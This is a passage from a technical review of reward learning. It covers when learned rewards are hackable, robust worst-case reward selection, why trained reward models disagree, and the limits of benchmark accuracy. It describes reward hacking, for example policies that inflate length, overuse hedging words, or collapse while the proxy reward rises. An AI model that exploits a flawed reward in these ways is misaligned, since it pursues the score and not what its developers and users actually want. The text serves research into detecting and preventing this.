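Here ε is the error that remains because the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, and C is a coverage factor that grows as the data cover the relevant behaviour less well. R_max is the largest possible reward, |F| is the number of reward functions the model can express, and N is the amount of data. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. If C = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the first term is 0.1, a thousand times ε. The bound applies even if the learner can choose any policy, so a reward model that can only approximate the true reward may still allow substantial harm when coverage is poor.

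### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for imperfect rewards that are safe to optimise however training goes. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a learned reward and the true reward are unhackable, improving the learned return never lowers the true return. The learned reward may still give equal returns to policies that the true reward distinguishes, so it could be a simplified version of the true one.

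Suppose the true scores for asking, quoting the label and declining are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned scores are 1, 1 and 0, which miss the difference between asking and quoting. Among the three policies that always give the same reply, the learned scores do not reverse the order of any pair. But they do reverse the order of two otherchatbots. One always quotes the label and has a return of 1 under both sets of scores. The other asks 60% of the time and declines 40% of the time, which gives it a true return of 1.2 but a learned return of 0.6. Training on the learned scores could therefore replace the better chatbot with the worse one.

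Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. If we again picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted counts of each action in each state, each reward function has a direction in which the return rises fastest. When these directions differ, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Any set of policies with room to move in every direction allows such a step.

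Considering only policies whose learned return is within some margin of the best still leaves room for a reversal, as does considering only nearly deterministic policies. Setting aside rewards that give every policy the same return, only a distance of zero, in the earlier sense, is strictly safe, but a small positive distance limits how much harm a reversal can do.

With a finite list of policies, however, every true reward has another reward function that is unhackable with it, is not constant across the list, and ranks the policies differently by adding or removing ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem, which fails if the points for all the policies lie on one line. For example, if a list of chatbots differs only in how often they ask rather than decline, any reward function that doesn't score them all equally must favour either more asking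 or less, so it can't tie only some of them.

Even with a finite list, a simplified reward can still be hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and a designer gives each room a reward of 1. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the designer's reward is unhackable. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together.

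An agent can also go wrong by planning with an inaccurate model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to this case. It shows that some policy will look better than another under the assumed transition probabilities but be worse under the true ones, unless both rank all policies identically or one makes every policy equally good. Here, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe approximation exists. However, the paper shows that reversals stay below a chosen size if the agent plans over a short enough horizon.

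Skalse and colleagues admit that strict unhackability is too demanding in one respect, because it counts policies that training would never find. For example, a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because it gives no credit to a policy that solves climate change. They stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and recommend using learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting, then checking the policies before deployment.

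*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition of hackability, relative to a base policy such as the untrained chatbot. A learned reward is hackable if it is positively correlated with the true reward on the base policy's data, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this definition and describes it as less strict.

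By this standard, learned scores of (1, 1, 0) are acceptable, because any policy that maximises them has a true return of at least 1, compared with 0.9 for the untrained chatbot. The reward model that misjudged the dangerous dose still fails, although its scores correlate at 0.99 with the true scores on the base policy's data. The looser definition therefore separates a harmless simplification from a dangerous error, but developers can't tell from a high correlation which of the two they have.

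### Choosing a policy while several rewards remain

When the data leave several reward functions standing, developers can minimise the worst-case loss, as Lazzati and Metelli recommend. Their framework, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, covers many uses of a learned reward. Let 𝓡 be the feasible reward set, and let the loss ℓ(r, x) be the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. The developers choose the x that solves

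min over x, max over r in 𝓡 of ℓ(r, x).

When the reward is used to train a policy, the loss is the policy's regret. For other uses, it might be the error in predicting how strongly somebody prefers one policy to another. Lazzati and Metelli call this minimum the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given use. Developers can use it to find out before deployment how bad the outcome could be, which they can't do if they just pick one reward function that fits the data, as is usual.

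Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, is for predicting how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return that any candidate reward allows and reports the midpoint, so its worst-case error is half the distance between the two. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some candidate reward satisfies all the constraints by some margin.

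One test of Rob-ReL used a small simulated road with three lanes, where a person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task was to predict how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer was 0.39. After one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, the remaining candidate reward functions gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary candidate could have led to an error of 1.64.

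The actual error was only 0.19, but the guarantee is weak because a range from −0.62 to 1.02 doesn't even show which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the smallest worst-case loss can still be too large. Developers then have to collect more feedback or accept a weaker kind of guarantee.

Minimising worst-case regret can also make a chatbot too cautious to be useful. Suppose the data leave two candidates for the paracetamol scores, (2, 1, 0) and (−20, 1, 0), and nobody seriously believes the second, in which asking for a child's weight is a disaster. If the chatbot asks with probability p and otherwise quotes the label, its regret is 1 − p under the first candidate and 21p under the second. The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/22, so the chatbot asks less than 5% of the time, even though asking is the best reply under the only plausible candidate.

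A developer willing to assign probabilities to the candidates would avoid this. If the second candidate had a probability below 1/22, always asking would have the highest expected return. Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst case because their setting provides no such probabilities, and a bad guess could rule out a real danger as easily as a far-fetched one. Collecting better data also avoids the dilemma, since a single reliable comparison in which people prefer asking to quoting the label would remove the second candidate and restore the best reply.

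Any rule the developers use protects them only against the reward functions in the set. The learner that assumed a discount rate of 0.79 would exclude the true reward function, because a dose worth 2.5 gives asking a return of 1.975 at that rate, while the pharmacist's behaviour implies a return of 2. Developers can widen the set to allow for such mistakes, but each reward function they add may raise the worst-case loss and cannot lower it.

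## How far trained reward models agree

Reward models trained on the same comparisons often disagree about new responses. If the cause is ambiguity, more comparisons of the same kind won't remove the disagreement. If the cause is a lack of reach, at least one of the models can't fit people's preferences with any parameter setting. The disagreement may also be noise from finite training, which more data or longer training would reduce. Some differences are harmless, such as those in the level of the scores or, when only the ranking matters, in their scale.

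### Ten reward heads on one frozen model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models that differed only in their final layer. They trained Gemma-2B-IT, Google's 2-billion-parameter language model, on about 50,000 comparisons from public datasets. They then froze it, attached nine more reward heads (final layers of 2,048 weights that turn the model's features into a score), and trained all ten heads for half a pass through the data. On four sets of questions from RewardBench, the ten scores for a preferred response had an average variance above 4.

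That variance reflects more than harmless constant offsets between the heads. Banerjee and colleagues also measured the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses, where any constant cancels, and this gap varied substantially across heads too.

But they did not remove differences in scale. Suppose three heads score two replies (2, 1), (14, 12) and (−3, −6). The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, with a variance of 1, yet all three heads rank the replies the same way and would train the same policy if developers adjusted β to match. The reported variance doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from scale, but counting how often two heads order a pair differently would.

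The remaining disagreement is probably noise from finite training. With the language model frozen, the Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of a head's weights. If the training pairs vary in all 2,048 features and the labels are noisy enough that no head fits them all, exactly one head minimises the loss, and all ten heads would reach it with enough training. The effect of the starting weights would last longest for combinations of features that barely vary in the training pairs, but a policy could still produce responses that vary in those combinations.

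Banerjee and colleagues made training more cautious by multiplying the penalty on each response by the variance of its score. Of 80 GPT-2 policies trained this way, 5% did worse than the starting policy according to a larger reward model, compared with 29% of 80 policies trained as usual. The average reward was about the same in both groups. However, variances above 3 also make the penalty several times larger overall, so showing that the variances themselves helped would require a comparison with a uniformly larger penalty.

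### Ensembles and the effect of pretraining

In an earlier study, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

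The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But when two models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 responses, they disagreed about the best one more than half the time. Differences in constants and scale can't explain this, because neither affects which response ranks first.

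Near-ties could explain some of the different picks, and any noisy model tends to score its own pick too high. Scores from other models provide stronger evidence. At every size, models from the same pretraining run as the model that made the pick scored it higher than models from different runs did. Training a policy against one of the models reduced agreement further, particularly when the penalty was weak.

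Eisenstein and colleagues combined five models into an ensemble, taking for example the median of their scores or the mean minus the standard deviation. Each model's scores can shift by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which would have made the median meaningless, so they added a small penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Ensembles beat single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

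No ensemble eliminated the errors its members shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Their disagreements show that the comparisons collected were not enough to determine which response was best. The study didn't vary the amount of preference data, so it does not show whether the cause was ambiguity or too little data.

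### The base model's influence

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data. They used reward models to score every token in the models' vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how words about individual achievement, such as "success", ranked against words about relationships, such as "love". Adding a constant to a model's scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change these ranks.

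Among ten leading public reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked achievement words higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which ranked relationship words higher. Llama and Gemma themselves differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

Public models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, and needed roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

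Finite data therefore explain part of the gap between Llama and Gemma. The persistent gap with Qwen could come from ambiguity, because preference datasets probably contain few one-word answers to questions like these. It could also come from limited reachability, because the researchers trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Training every weight on more comparisons that include such answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

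The base model also affects how a reward model scores whole responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, even after accounting for differences in training data.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

Two reward models can share their data, loss and base model and still generalise differently because they compute the score differently. An explicit reward model applies a reward head to the features of the whole response. An implicit one uses the reward defined by DPO, which depends on the probability of each token. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that implicit reward models rely more on the exact words than explicit ones do.

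Their explanation is easiest to follow when the features are frozen. After one training step on an explicit model, the score of a new response changes in proportion to

φ(new) · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)).

A paraphrase of the chosen response has similar features, so its score rises too, even if the two share no words.

For an implicit model, suppose every response is a single token. The model stores a list of weights w for each token, and the features h(x) of the prompt determine the probabilities through

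log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x) = (w_chosen − w_rejected) · h(x).

Training changes only the weights of tokens that appear in the comparisons. Two tokens that never appear keep their original weights, so their implicit rewards stay equal, and accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50% however long training continues. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that a training step can lower the reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one.

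One test used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were 100% accurate and the implicit ones about 2% accurate, averaged over four base models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

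Two reward functions fit the same comparisons perfectly but rank the paraphrases in nearly opposite ways. More comparisons of the same eight responses couldn't show which function is right. The data left the paraphrase ranking ambiguous, and here the choice of architecture determined it.

The differences were smaller in more realistic tests with six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
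|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, which the explanation about wording doesn't predict. Razin and colleagues don't determine why.

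They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models were 99.3% accurate on new networks and explicit models 98.0%, even though the implicit models couldn't produce a single correct route.

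### Different scores for equally good answers

The best reward models agree with the preferred answers 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% of the time on the harder RewardBench 2. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that these figures hide a fault they call oversensitivity, where a reward model gives different scores to equally good answers. For example, a language model asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 might answer Novak Djokovic (men's singles) or Robert Farah (men's doubles). Both are correct, but a leading reward model, Skywork V1, scored them −1.3 and −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

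They replace accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the chance that a reward model scores the better of two unequal answers higher by more than some tolerance. Specificity is the chance that it scores two equally good answers within that tolerance of each other.

A reward model can perfectly rank answers of different quality and still have low specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole-number levels, and the score is the level plus an error spread evenly between −½ and ½. The errors are too small to put a worse answer above a better one. But two answers at the same level score within ε of each other with probability only ε(2 − ε), which is 19% for ε = 0.1.

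Viswanathan and colleagues tested four public reward models on RewardBench 2 questions with several correct answers. They normalised the scores for each prompt, so differences in constants and scale did not affect the results. Discriminative ability ranged from 93% to 99%, but specificity was only 35% to 45%.

These figures treat all correct answers to a question as equally good. If people prefer to hear about a famous singles champion, unequal scores are accurate. Otherwise they are errors, which could be noise or something the model learned from its data. Specificity alone doesn't distinguish the two, and neither implies ambiguity or a lack of reach.

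A reward model that scores a minor preference accurately can still harm the policy trained on it. In one experiment, 80% of the comparisons rewarded following instructions, and the other 20% favoured the more hedged of two equally correct answers. A policy trained on the resulting reward model at first followed instructions better, then got worse as it filled its answers with words like "possibly".

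Viswanathan and colleagues group answers whose scores are too close to separate reliably and give each group a whole-number reward. With one reward model, grouping raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. Policies trained with grouping did clearly better than those trained without it in ten of 24 comparisons, and the rest showed no significant difference.

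### Audits with altered prompts and responses

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes that shouldn't matter make reward models less confident in the preferred response. Five changes altered the prompt, for example by adding typos, a random username or a meaningless link. Five others altered the responses, for example by using synonyms, adding formatting or translating them. For each pair of responses, they calculated the Bradley–Terry probability of the preferred one before and after the change, then tested whether the average drop was larger than chance would produce.

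In one study, 21 of 26 reward models failed on chat questions. Changing the responses reduced performance more than changing the prompts did. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and substituting synonyms did the same to 20. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change this measure, but rescaling them does. A model with widely spread scores gives probabilities near 0% or 100%, which barely move when the gap between scores changes slightly. The sizes of the drops are therefore not fully comparable between models.

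The results show that many reward models fail to keep the same preference when the wording changes, but they don't explain why. In the Skywork series, for example, the 27-billion-parameter model built on Gemma had no significant drop under any change, while the 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama had eight. The smaller model might lack the capacity to ignore wording, or its training might have settled on a different reward function.

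Zang and colleagues also used ten of the reward models to train two policies each, one on ordinary chat prompts and one with the changes added. The more fragile a reward model was in the audit, the worse its second policy did compared with its first (rank correlation −0.88). They had chosen five robust and five fragile models, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

### What benchmark accuracy leaves open

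A reward model's benchmark accuracy is often a poor guide to how useful it will be in training. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models that had similar scores on several benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with the resulting policies' performance, and accuracy on the policies' own training prompts was a better guide.

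*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. Its smallest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, tended to reward longer and longer responses, while its largest, with 72 billion, kept response length much more stable. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing reward models the way developers will use them.

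Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can't establish identifiability, because it measures one reward function, while identifiability concerns every reward function that fits the data. Suppose a benchmark checks only that asking for the child's weight and quoting the label both score higher than declining. Two reward functions that score these three replies (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) are both 100% accurate but rank different replies first. A larger benchmark that also compared asking with quoting would distinguish them, but any finite benchmark omits almost all possible responses, including the rare ones that cause an error–regret mismatch.

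Accuracy also cannot establish reachability. A perfect score shows that one parameter setting orders the tested pairs correctly. It does not show that any setting leads to the intended policy, because the policy also depends on the size of the reward gaps and on the rewards of other responses. A low score may only mean that training failed to find a good setting.

A more direct test for ambiguity is to search for a second reward function that fits equally well. Developers could train one reward model on their comparisons, then train another to make the same predictions on those comparisons while scoring a chosen set of other responses as differently as possible. They would have to standardise each prompt's scores before measuring the difference, to remove constants and scale. If the difference shrinks as they add comparisons of the same kind, it came from a shortage of data, but if it persists,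 the data are probably ambiguous. Failing to find a second reward function wouldn't prove that none exists.

People could then judge the responses on which the two models differ most. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses a similar method to rank existing reward models. The five most disputed pairs for every two models compared gave nearly the same ranking as 100 pairs, while rankings based on randomly chosen pairs varied much more from run to run.

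To test whether a reward model can reach particular scores, developers could choose target scores for a list of responses and train the model directly on them. The targets should not come from votes, because votes can contain cycles that no scores fit, and Chatbot Arena's votes appear to contain such cycles. A close fit proves that the model can reach the target scores, but a poor fit may again reflect a failure of training rather than a limit of the model.

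With a frozen language model and a linear reward head, developers can settle the question for rankings. They need to know whether any weights η satisfy

η · (φ(better) − φ(worse)) ≥ 1

for every pair on the list, which a linear program can determine. If there is no solution, no head ranks every pair correctly. To be informative, the list usually has to contain more pairs than the head has weights, though a single pair is enough if both responses have the same frozen features.
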